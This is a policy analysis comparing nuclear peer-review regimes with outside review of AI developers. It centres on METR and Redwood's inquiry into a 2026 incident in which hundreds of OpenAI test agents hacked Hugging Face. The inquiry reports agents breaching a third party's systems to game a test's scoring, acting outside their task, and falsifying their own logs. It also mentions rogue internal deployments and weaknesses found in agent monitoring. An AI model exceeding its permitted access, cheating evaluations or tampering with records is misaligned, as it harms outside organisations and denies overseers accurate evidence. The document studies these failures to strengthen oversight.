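The table compares these approaches with the eight features of an IRRS mission. "Unsettled" means the answer depends on rules or contracts that have not yet been shown to work in practice.

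| Feature | Public grading | Invited review | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared written standard | Partial: the institute's indicators, which companies did not agree | No: the company's policy and the reviewer's judgement | Partial: California's law sets topics, while developers set thresholds |
| Invitation | No | Yes | Illinois: no. White House accord: yes, in effect |
| Self-assessment | Partial: a survey, which five of nine companies answered | Yes: the risk report | Partial: the published framework |
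| Reviewers from peer bodies | No: academics and campaigners | Partial: specialists, but not from another developer | No: auditors or evaluators |
| Access to papers, people and work | Little beyond public documents | Partial: confidential papers and answers from staff | Unsettled |
| Graded findings tied to a clause | Partial: grades, without clauses | Partial: graded objections to specific claims | Unsettled |
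| Action plan with follow-up | Partial: a new edition twice a year | Partial: an updated review | Illinois: yearly audits. Otherwise unsettled |
| Publication | Yes | Yes, after the company's redactions | Unsettled |

### Reporting which findings were closed

Reviewers of AI developers often return, but they do not necessarily check whether a company has acted on their earlier recommendations. The Index comes out twice a year and shows whether a company's grade has risen or fallen. If OpenAI's grade rises next winter, readers will not know whether the company has stopped its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group or improved something else. The British IRRS follow-up, by contrast, reported which recommendations were closed.

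METR has come closer. Its list of *Updates* includes a 2025 summary of its advice on OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, an open model, and OpenAI's response. METR's two versions of the May review also show what one correction by Anthropic would achieve. But METR removed the objections because it expected Anthropic to make the changes. An IRRS team can likewise close a finding when it is confident that the host will finish the work, but someone still has to check later that the host did.

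METR's objections would be easy to track because most came with a remedy. The table lists five of them, each with a test that a follow-up review could apply. The tests are illustrative, though several are close to METR's own recommendations.

| Objection in May 2026 | METR's rating | A follow-up could close it if |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer in the survey covered everything from 0 to 50 per cent | Significant | Employees can give any percentage |
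| Partial automation could also speed up progress dramatically | Significant | The next report assesses the speed of research as well as full automation |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant | The next report compares AI's progress in several fields |
| The survey had only 16 responses | Minor | The sample is larger, and the report says how long each person had used the model |
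| The wording encouraged reassuring answers | Minor | Someone outside the project has approved neutral wording |

Such a table would take a reviewer a few days to complete. It would also expose a common way of avoiding criticism, replacing the disputed method with another. If Anthropic stopped using the survey, the reviewer could close the objections to the survey's wording but would have to check whether the new evidence was any better.

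A follow-up review tied to the developer's next risk report would be more useful than one on the IAEA's schedule. Anthropic's next risk report came out only three months after METR's May review and covered newer models. Reviewers would need to carry over objections to the company's reasoning and drop those that concerned only a retired model.

### Who pays, and who speaks freely

Most IRRS reviewers are paid by their own country's regulator, not by the host. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR also accepts no compensation from the companies it reviews, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

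Reviewers can have social ties to developers as well as financial ones. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. The objection about authority is the strongest, since it would apply equally to a reviewer with no friends in the industry. Nuclear regulators also know one another, and METR's disagreement with Anthropic in November, two months after Gyges wrote, suggests that METR's social ties do not prevent unwelcome findings. One case cannot show how often those ties soften its findings.

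Accenture raises more familiar concerns because Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. A firm as large as Accenture could meet both conditions and still want to please a valuable partner. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators who work inside AI companies should have no other significant business with those companies. One remedy would be for all the large developers to pay into a common fund and for an outside body to choose the reviewer.

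Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public purpose, may request an outside review of a risk report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not done so for the August report. A request from the trust would carry more weight than one from the managers whose work was under review.

Even a well-funded, independent reviewer has to choose between candour and publicity. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers knew how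 much they were taking on trust but could not check the reasoning.

Public grading has the opposite weakness, because anyone can check the evidence but the company has chosen most of it. The two methods would work better together. The Index could give credit to a company that invites a confidential review and publishes its list of open findings, which would reward candour without requiring the company to reveal its secrets. If graders lowered the company's mark for each finding, it would have less reason to disclose problems.

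### Could rivals review each other?

Nuclear operators have their own review system, run by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which they founded in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident. WANO sends teams of staff from other operators to a member's plant, and the teams report in confidence to the plant's managers. Operators take part because a serious accident at one plant can turn the public and governments against all of them.

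AI developers have a similar interest in one another's safety, and their staff are well placed to spot where a rival might be neglecting it. But AI developers compete for the same customers, whereas many power companies sell electricity in different regions. Developers' training methods are also among their most valuable secrets. Anthropic withheld evidence from the public because it could help other developers, so it would be very unlikely to show that evidence to a review team from OpenAI.

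Competition law is another obstacle. It generally lets rivals cooperate on safety standards, but it restricts agreements to limit supply and exchanges of commercial plans. Delaying a release is the most important recommendation a safety team could make, but it would also look the most like collusion if it came from a competitor. Lawyers could keep prices, customers and release dates out of the discussions, and governments could approve the arrangement in advance. Other developers, such as Cohere, would still need a way to join.

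A neutral reviewer avoids most of this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents they used internally. The companies gave their information to METR, not to each other. Except where the report noted otherwise, METR's conclusions did not rest on redacted material. But engineers from one company did not see how another handled the same problem, which is much of what a WANO visit offers.

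Rivals could share that kind of experience on narrow subjects where secrecy brings little advantage. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's models and published the results, and neither had to reveal how it trained its models. Containment during cyber tests would be a good next subject, since both companies have had agents escape into other organisations' systems. A small review team could include one engineer from a rival, while a neutral body held the confidential papers and decided what information the engineer could take back to their employer.

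## Reviewing a developer that has no plant to visit: the Hugging Face inquiry

A nuclear review team inspects a power station, but a team that toured an AI developer's offices and data centres would learn little about how safely the company builds and uses its models. In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating a serious incident, and their experience gives a good idea of what reviewers could examine instead.

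### Three weeks at a nuclear plant

The IAEA created its Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) service for nuclear plants in 1982, after the Three Mile Island accident, and held the first mission at Kori in South Korea in 1983. By October 2021 it had carried out 211 missions at 118 plants in 37 countries, according to an IAEA brochure (2021).

The operator requests a mission 18 to 24 months ahead, through its national regulator or another government body. The IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022) set out a procedure that shares much with that of an IRRS mission, but the IAEA does more to prepare the host. The team leader visits the plant 12 to 18 months in advance and trains its staff in the reviewers' methods. The plant can also send people to observe or join a mission elsewhere. Its staff then assess their own work against IAEA standards. If they find a gap, they can write it up as the reviewers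 would, with its causes and an action plan, and the team may accept it as a "self-identified issue".

Two IAEA officials lead a team of up to 16 reviewers, according to an IAEA guide (2023). Each reviewer has at least ten years' experience in the nuclear field, and the team covers at least ten subjects, including maintenance, training, chemistry and emergency planning.

A mission lasts about two and a half weeks. One at Novovoronezh in Russia ran from 13 to 30 January 2025 (IAEA, 2025). After an opening meeting and a tour of the plant, the reviewers have about nine days to read documents, interview staff and watch people work. They give priority to watching, and the plant should keep to its normal schedule so that they see typical work. A reviewer who notices a technician skipping a step in a procedure can ask why, check whether her training covered the step, and see whether her colleagues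 skip it too. Every afternoon the reviewers go over the day's facts with the plant's staff.

The team groups related facts into an "issue", which states the underlying problem, its possible effect on safety and the relevant IAEA standard. The recommendation describes what the plant should achieve but lets the plant choose the method.

A smaller team, drawn mainly from the original one, returns 12 to 18 months later for four or five days. It judges whether the plant has resolved each issue, made satisfactory progress on it or made too little progress. To resolve an issue, the plant must deal with the root cause, not just the examples the reviewers saw. In 35 follow-ups between 2012 and 2018, plants had resolved or made satisfactory progress on more than 95 per cent of findings, according to the IAEA.

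### What the site supplies

The physical site makes much of this possible by setting the limits of the review, because everyone can agree which reactor the team is examining and who runs it. At Novovoronezh the team reviewed Units 4 and 6, and an earlier team had reviewed Unit 5 in 2015. An AI model, by contrast, may exist in many saved versions with different safeguards, and staff, customers and automated tests may be using several of them at once.

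At a plant, a reviewer can also watch the work being done, for example by standing in the control room while operators respond to an alarm. When thousands of AI agents work at the same time, most of what they do is recorded as text, which they produce faster than anyone can read.

The equipment at a plant also stays largely the same between visits, so a follow-up team can check a valve that leaked on the first visit. An AI developer may have retired the faulty model by then. If the fault did not recur, the team could not easily tell whether the company had fixed the cause or merely replaced the model.

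### The invitation to OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents ended on 13 July 2026. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity six days later and told Hugging Face the next day. Experts still disagree about whether the cause was misaligned AI or poor engineering, but how outsiders investigated the break-in matters more for soft review.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, would assess how the models had behaved. It had already brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help establish what had happened on the networks. METR and Redwood carried out a joint inquiry and published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). METR took no payment, as usual, but its free use of OpenAI's models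 was worth roughly $400,000.

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, why they did it, whether they hid it, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI added the last question. The others were close to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations.

Everything else was out of scope, including how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned remedies were adequate. METR had argued that a full investigation should look for the root cause in training, and accepted that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

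The agreement also left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. That omission became more important in November, when California sued OpenAI and the state's attorney general claimed that the incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Six days with the records

OpenAI first gave the reviewers two days on its premises. After they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice in August, for two days each time. On the early visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

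The reviewers then checked how complete their set of transcripts was. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board. Any review based on records needs a check like this, because a missing file is much harder to notice than a room that reviewers can't enter during a plant visit.

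They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data from OpenAI's computer systems but could not search those systems themselves. They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, but not the unreleased research model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model, and said its own researchers could not use it either.

Three people working for six days had 18 person-days, while a full OSART team of 16 has about 144 for fieldwork alone. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to AI agents powered by Sol. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The reviewers did not catch Sol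 lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

No accident investigator would willingly let a participant summarise the evidence, but otherwise most of it would have gone unread. Future reviewers could use an open model from another developer, running on the host's computers to keep confidential information on site. They would have to check that the model was good enough for the job.

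### What the reviewers concluded

The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that people had previously believed only one or two agents were responsible. The reviewers thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat, rather than to steal the answers. Some agents recognised that the attack fell outside their task and took part anyway.

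Some agents had also experimented with falsifying their own records. The reviewers found small and obvious falsifications in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. They saw no sign of more serious tampering but could not rule it out. Nuclear reviewers may have to deal with faulty instruments or dishonest staff, but not with a reactor that alters its own readings. AI reviewers therefore need logs stored where the model cannot reach them, preferably with a copy held by someone else.

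OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. It also limited the reviewers to thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, though their private report to the company had more than a hundred. The reviewers stated that, except where they said so, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. These terms were better than those of two months earlier, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's entire post on Sol before publication.

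Wijk and colleagues also disclosed that they knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders after an accident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stood by their conclusions. Any reviewer who depends on invitations, including an OSART team, has the same incentive, though losing one host would harm the IAEA less than losing OpenAI would harm METR.

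### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. It was 37 pages long and the outside report was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and did not check its claims.

Much of OpenAI's report concerns matters the outsiders had agreed not to examine. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity, which they traced to a cybersecurity test. Those on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI took the affected service offline in response to a second alert on 5 July. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the events that ended in the Hugging Face intrusion began the next day. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

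An OSART team would probably have examined the decision of 27 June at length. It would have interviewed the people on call, read their instructions, asked whether they had the authority to stop a test, and watched how they handle alerts now. Readers have only the company's account of this episode. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on both reports, also criticizes OpenAI for quoting almost none of the reasoning of its models or its employees.

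OpenAI's promised improvements would be a good subject for a follow-up visit. According to CyberScoop, the company will restrict network access during tests, alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem, and pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it. A reviewer could set off a harmless alarm and time the response.

### What can stand in for a site

The inquiry suggests five things that reviewers could examine in place of a plant. The table shows how much of each was available to METR and Redwood.

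| Substitute | What reviewers could learn | Access in the Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Training and deployment records | Where a behaviour came from and which versions are in use | Transcripts of the incident, but nothing on training |
| Internal use of models | How staff supervise AI agents in everyday work | Only whether the models involved were in internal use |
| Safety staff | How people respond to warnings, and who can stop work | Interviews with nine researchers |
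| Computing clusters | What is running, how well it is isolated and whether the logs are complete | Data on request, with no direct access |
| Model weights (the files that make up a model) | Whether the same model repeats the behaviour in other conditions | Sol only |

Other reviews have looked more closely at the internal use of models. In its pilot assessment of four developers in early 2026, METR concluded that their internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" without the company's knowledge or permission, but could not make it robust against serious countermeasures. In October, METR (2026) reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and had found several new weaknesses. This is similar to watching an emergency drill at a nuclear plant, because it tests how the safety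 system works in practice instead of relying on documents that describe it.

The substitutes would also need some of the qualities of a real site. Reviewers could define the limits of a review by naming the training run and the model versions it produced. To see ordinary practice, they could pick several days at random and read the alerts, messages and decisions from each. For the follow-up, the developer could keep a sealed copy of the model so that reviewers could test it again under strict isolation, even after the company had retired it. OpenAI's encrypted research model would be an obvious candidate, although a stored copy of a dangerous model could be stolen.

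Reviewers can test a model without taking its weights away. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, the company could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Similar arrangements could let a reviewer test a closed model without revealing the prompts to its developer.

### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

A more ambitious substitute for a site visit is to embed evaluators at the developer. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators can follow a model through training and see decisions as staff make them, which is useful because the technology may change completely between two visits.

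The companies were slower to agree on publication. As late as 5 October, both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had moved in. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have desks, company equipment, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The evaluators cannot see customer data or privileged legal discussions, and normally cannot see the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports and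 can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly.

These are the best terms any developer has publicly offered METR in the cases described here. But Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from evaluators it has not worked with before. An evaluator with no ties to the company would therefore have less freedom to criticise it than one that has already worked with it.

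### Four shorter projects at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table draws mainly on OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees the evaluators can interview |
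| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Covers a single run, with a wider study of monitoring still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

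The agreements fill some of the gaps in the Hugging Face inquiry, particularly by opening up training data and saved versions of models. They still give much less access than an employee has, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. Apollo's six-person team will stay for four months, and Transluce's first project lasts six weeks. thezvi notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is the most serious omission, because the main purpose of an OSART mission is to compare practice with written rules.

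Under an unusual rule in its agreement, Apollo cannot publish what employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour, but it also means that Apollo cannot report a problem based only on one employee's account, even an honest one.

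Employees may be reluctant to talk anyway. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three of them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, others at the company now have reason to be cautious. A written list of what employees may tell evaluators, with a promise not to punish them for sharing it, would help both sides.

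### How residents lose their independence

An evaluator who shares an office with a company's staff for months will come to like some of them and may start to see problems as they do. Embedded evaluators also know the company can end the arrangement. The IAEA limits both risks by choosing a new team for each OSART mission and sending it home after three weeks. Some nuclear inspectors do stay at plants, including the NRC's resident inspectors in the United States, but they work for a regulator with power over the operator, and the NRC moves them to another post after a few years.

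Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks this comparison counts against the company, because banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

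Secrecy may add to the problem. Anthropic does not let the six share their work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. This protects the company's secrets but leaves fewer people who could tell the residents they were becoming too lenient.

One solution would be to separate collecting evidence from judging it. Residents could follow the models and keep the records. A visiting team could come twice a year, question both the residents and the company, and write the findings. Rotating the residents regularly would also help. Both measures would need more qualified people than METR and its peers now have.

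### Tests that cause harm

The 1986 Chernobyl explosion happened during a test run by the plant's own staff, not by visiting reviewers. AI reviewers often run the dangerous system themselves. UK AISI's August 2026 report on unauthorised actions by agents in its own test runs showed that government testers, like developers, can lose control of an evaluation. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered real computer systems during evaluations. It has since resumed its paused outside cybersecurity tests with new controls, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026). Tom's Guide reports that METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents too.

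Safer tests may be less informative. Evaluators switch off safeguards to find the worst a model can do, and they use realistic environments because models may behave differently in artificial ones. OpenAI found that models' tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the settings used in ChatGPT. A test with those settings would be much less risky, but it would show little about what a thief could do with the weights. Realistic tests also have limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very difficult to ensure that results applied outside the test's specific settings.

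Investigating an accident can carry some of the same risk. Sol's cybersecurity safeguards at first interfered with the METR and Redwood inquiry, so OpenAI let the reviewers use the model without them. The reviewers then ran large groups of Sol agents on detailed records of an attack that Sol had taken part in. They had good reasons for this and reported no harm from it, but it was riskier than just reading documents.

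Reviewers therefore need safety rules of their own. An OSART reviewer has to complete the plant's access training before starting work. An AI review team and its host could agree in writing, before any test, which networks the model can reach, who watches it as it runs, and who can stop it. They would also have to plan for people outside the agreement, since OpenAI could consent to a test of its own models but not on behalf of Hugging Face. If a test affected an outside organisation, the evaluator should have to tell that organisation immediately and publish an account of what went wrong, as UK AISI did.

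## National reports and peer questioning: the Convention on Nuclear Safety and the Hiroshima framework

Visiting a regulator, a plant or a company requires scarce experts and a willing host. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty with 98 parties, relies mainly on written reports instead. Each party must report on its own nuclear safety and let the other parties question the report. AI companies have answered a common questionnaire under a G7 scheme since 2025, but nobody is obliged to question their answers.

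### A binding duty to take part

Governments opened the treaty for signature in 1994, and it came into force in October 1996. It covers only civil nuclear power plants on land. Its main obligations are broad:

- Article 6 requires each party to review its existing plants, make all reasonably practicable improvements, and shut a plant down as soon as practicable if it cannot be made safe enough.
- Articles 7 and 8 require licensing, inspection and enforcement, and a regulator that is separate from any body promoting nuclear energy.
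- Article 9 gives the licence holder prime responsibility for safety.
- Articles 10 to 19 cover matters such as staff, money, radiation protection, emergency plans, siting, design and operation.
- Articles 5, 20 and 21 require national reports and regular review meetings, no more than three years apart.

A government that falls short faces questions from the other parties but no penalty. This makes the procedure about as soft as an IRRS mission, except that a party cannot lawfully decline it. Britain, for example, must submit a report every three years for other countries to review, as its regulator, ONR (2026), explains. A government can avoid the questions by staying out of the treaty. Iran, which has hosted an IRRS mission, is not a party.

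The two systems also use each other's findings. IRRS teams take account of findings from the review meetings, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS)*, and national reports describe what a country has done about the findings of earlier missions.

### From report to meeting

For the latest meeting, in April 2026, governments had to submit their reports by 1 September 2025. Other parties could send written questions until 15 December, and answers were due by 16 March. Delegates then met in Vienna for two weeks.

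In the first week they met in seven country groups, each of which included countries with large nuclear programmes, countries with small ones and countries with no plants. A country presents its report to its group and takes further questions, and the group then agrees a short review of that country by consensus. In the review, the group can name suggestions, good practices and areas of good performance, which mean much the same as in an IRRS report. It can also name a "challenge", which is a difficult task or a weakness to fix.

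France's experience shows the work involved. Its regulator sent questions to more than 80 countries and received over 240, which its staff and the plant operators answered, according to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). In Vienna, an executive from the power company EDF spoke alongside the regulator. The group credited France with one good practice, the industry's plan for its future workforce, and nine areas of good performance. It also identified two key issues: the regulator has to examine several applications for new reactors at once and take a position on running old ones beyond 60 years.

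### The April 2026 meeting

Participation was high among countries with nuclear plants and patchy among the rest, according to the *Summary Report* (2026) by the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

| Participation | Parties (of 98) |
|---|---|
| Have plants operating, under construction or permanently shut down | 37 |
| Attended the meeting | 87 |
| Attended but did not present a report | 8 |
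| Submitted no report | 13 |
| Submitted a report late | 11 |
| Asked no written questions | 33 |

Thirteen parties submitted no report, and none of them has a nuclear power plant. The parties asked 5,481 written questions. They received 96 per cent of the answers on time and never received answers to 79 questions. Bangladesh, which is building its first nuclear plant, was one of three parties that did not respond to the questions they were asked.

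The country groups named 22 good practices, 207 areas of good performance, 164 challenges and 57 suggestions. Many countries had the same concerns, including recruiting and keeping skilled staff, extreme weather, and unreliable supplies of parts. The groups still judged countries by different standards, even though the parties had introduced checklists to make the results more consistent.

The war in Ukraine made it difficult to agree on the summary. Ukraine has lost control of its Zaporizhzhia plant to Russia, and both governments claimed the right to report on it. ASNR described the discussions as lively, but the parties adopted a text by consensus. They also agreed that they needed to discuss which newer types of reactor the treaty covers.

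The next meeting is in April 2029. The three-year cycle can slip. The parties merged two meetings because of the pandemic and held no regular review between 2017 and 2023. An AI scheme would need a much shorter cycle, and the nuclear process could fit into one, since its written stages took less than seven months.

### The amendment that failed

By the time of the Fukushima Daiichi accident in 2011, the parties had held four regular review meetings, and Japan had taken part in them. In 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required new plants to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid long-term contamination outside the site. Countries would also have had to apply these objectives to existing plants when deciding what to improve.

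That last part could have required expensive changes to old reactors. Opponents, including the United States, also feared that ratification would take years and leave countries bound by different versions of the treaty. At a diplomatic conference in February 2015, the parties concluded that they could not reach consensus on the amendment.

The convention's parties instead unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which contains much of the Swiss idea but is not legally binding. Under the declaration, new plants should meet the objective on contamination, while owners of existing plants should regularly assess their safety and make "reasonably practicable" improvements in good time.

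The declaration has more effect than an ordinary political statement because governments write about it in their national reports, which other governments can question. In 2026 the parties concluded that the reports confirmed "continued alignment" with its principles. That conclusion is weak evidence of safer plants, since each government described its own record and all of them had to agree on the wording. But a similar arrangement could be useful for AI, because governments that could not agree on a binding limit for dangerous capabilities might still agree to report regularly on a non-binding one.

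### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who followed the code. The resulting questionnaire launched in February 2025.

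The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions, many with several parts, in seven sections. It asked, for instance, how a company tests whether a model is ready to leave development, how it protects model weights, whether it reports incidents publicly, and how it labels AI-generated content. Only one question called for a yes or no answer. At the end, the company ticked a box to confirm that its answers were accurate.

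Twenty-five organisations filed in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, several large Japanese companies and a Korean school. Meta and xAI did not file, and no Chinese company has filed in either round.

The OECD opened a second round in May 2026 with a revised questionnaire and received 31 reports between June and September. The questionnaire has tick-boxes as well as free text, different questions for developers and users of AI, and new questions about AI agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed again, and Cohere filed for the first time. More than 50 organisations had pledged to take part, according to the OECD (2026), but only about 20 of them appeared on its list of reports by late November. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those missing. They may yet file, because the OECD has moved the cut-off for its next analysis from 1 September to 15 January 2027,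 as its *Inside AI risk management* notes.

### What analysts learned from the answers

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed the first 20 reports. In its press release, the OECD (2025) said it found that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to test models and reduce risks. However, the OECD does not review or verify what companies submit, so the finding is about what they claim to do.

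Others were more critical of the format. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) attributed the wide variation in the answers partly to the unstructured form. The reports also varied in length. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American think tank Brookings, listed a 10-page report from the Japanese company ABEJA and a 23-page one from Amazon. It concluded that the format made companies hard to compare, that it was unclear who the reports were for, and that the information needed stronger verification.

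The revised form makes it easier to count answers. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations in the second round build or deploy AI agents, and that 20 of those reported specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight of the 26 described assessments that also covered the tools, data and outside systems an agent can reach. The other 18 may also do this but not have mentioned it, and in the nuclear procedure another party would ask them.

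| Step | Convention on Nuclear Safety | Hiroshima framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Governments | Mostly companies |
| Duty to report | Binding | None |
| Frequency | Every three years | The OECD invites yearly updates |
| Written questions from peers | Yes, with a deadline for answers | None |
| Discussion | Country groups | None required |
| Result | Challenges, suggestions and good practices for each country | OECD analysis of the answers as a whole |
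| Publication | After the meeting, unless the government objects | Every report in full |

The Hiroshima framework does better on publication than the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but it has no equivalent to the Convention's peer questioning. Without such questioning, a company can give a vague answer and leave it unchanged until it decides to file again.

### Three questions for OpenAI

Question 2c of the first questionnaire asked when and how a company tests its models in secure environments. OpenAI answered in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it did "certain types of testing" in such environments, such as tests of models it had not yet shown more widely, tests with sensitive data, and adversarial exercises that needed a controlled setting. It protected these environments with restricted access, audit logs and monitoring.

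This is a reasonable answer to a broad question, but it would be hard to check. A peer following the nuclear procedure might send these questions:

| Question | Reason for asking |
|---|---|
| Do you always test hacking ability in a secure environment, and who can approve an exception? | OpenAI wrote "certain types of testing" and did not list hacking tests. |
| What stops a model from reaching the internet or another organisation's systems during a test, and when did you last try to defeat that barrier? | Restricted access and audit logs mainly control people. An AI agent might find its own way out. |
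| Who receives the monitoring alerts, how quickly must they respond, and can they stop a test themselves? | OpenAI mentioned monitoring but did not explain what happens after an alert. |

All three subjects mattered in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The activity leading up to it had begun in May, according to Fortune, and staff on call had let a test continue after an alert in June. A careful reader could have written these questions from the 2025 answer alone, though picking the right ones is much easier after an accident. Answering them might not have prevented the break-in, but it would have made OpenAI check, more than a year earlier, who had the authority to stop a test.

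OpenAI has since said that it monitors its agents' reasoning and tool use more closely. It also filed a new report in the second round, so a peer would now read that report first and ask only about what was still unclear.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers most of the questions, including 2c, by referring readers to sections of the company's website. This avoids repetition and keeps the information current, but it also means the answers can change after filing. The page now called Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* mentions California's SB 53, which became law months after Anthropic filed its report. A peer questioning the report could not be sure of seeing the company's original answer. The OECD could solve this by requiring companies to attach a dated copy of any page they cite.

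### Should the company or its government report?

Companies know far more than governments about how they test and store their models. But a company cannot explain why its country has no authority that can stop a release, or what the government would do if a model escaped. A foreign government also has more reason to expect an answer from another government than from a company.

In the nuclear system, the government is responsible for the national report and the industry helps to write it. ASNR's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) says that the French regulator coordinates the report, with outside contributions. NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) names the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, as joint preparer. In both countries the regulator already had the power to check the industry's claims through inspections. CAISI has no such power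 over OpenAI or Anthropic, so an American report on AI might largely repeat the companies' own claims.

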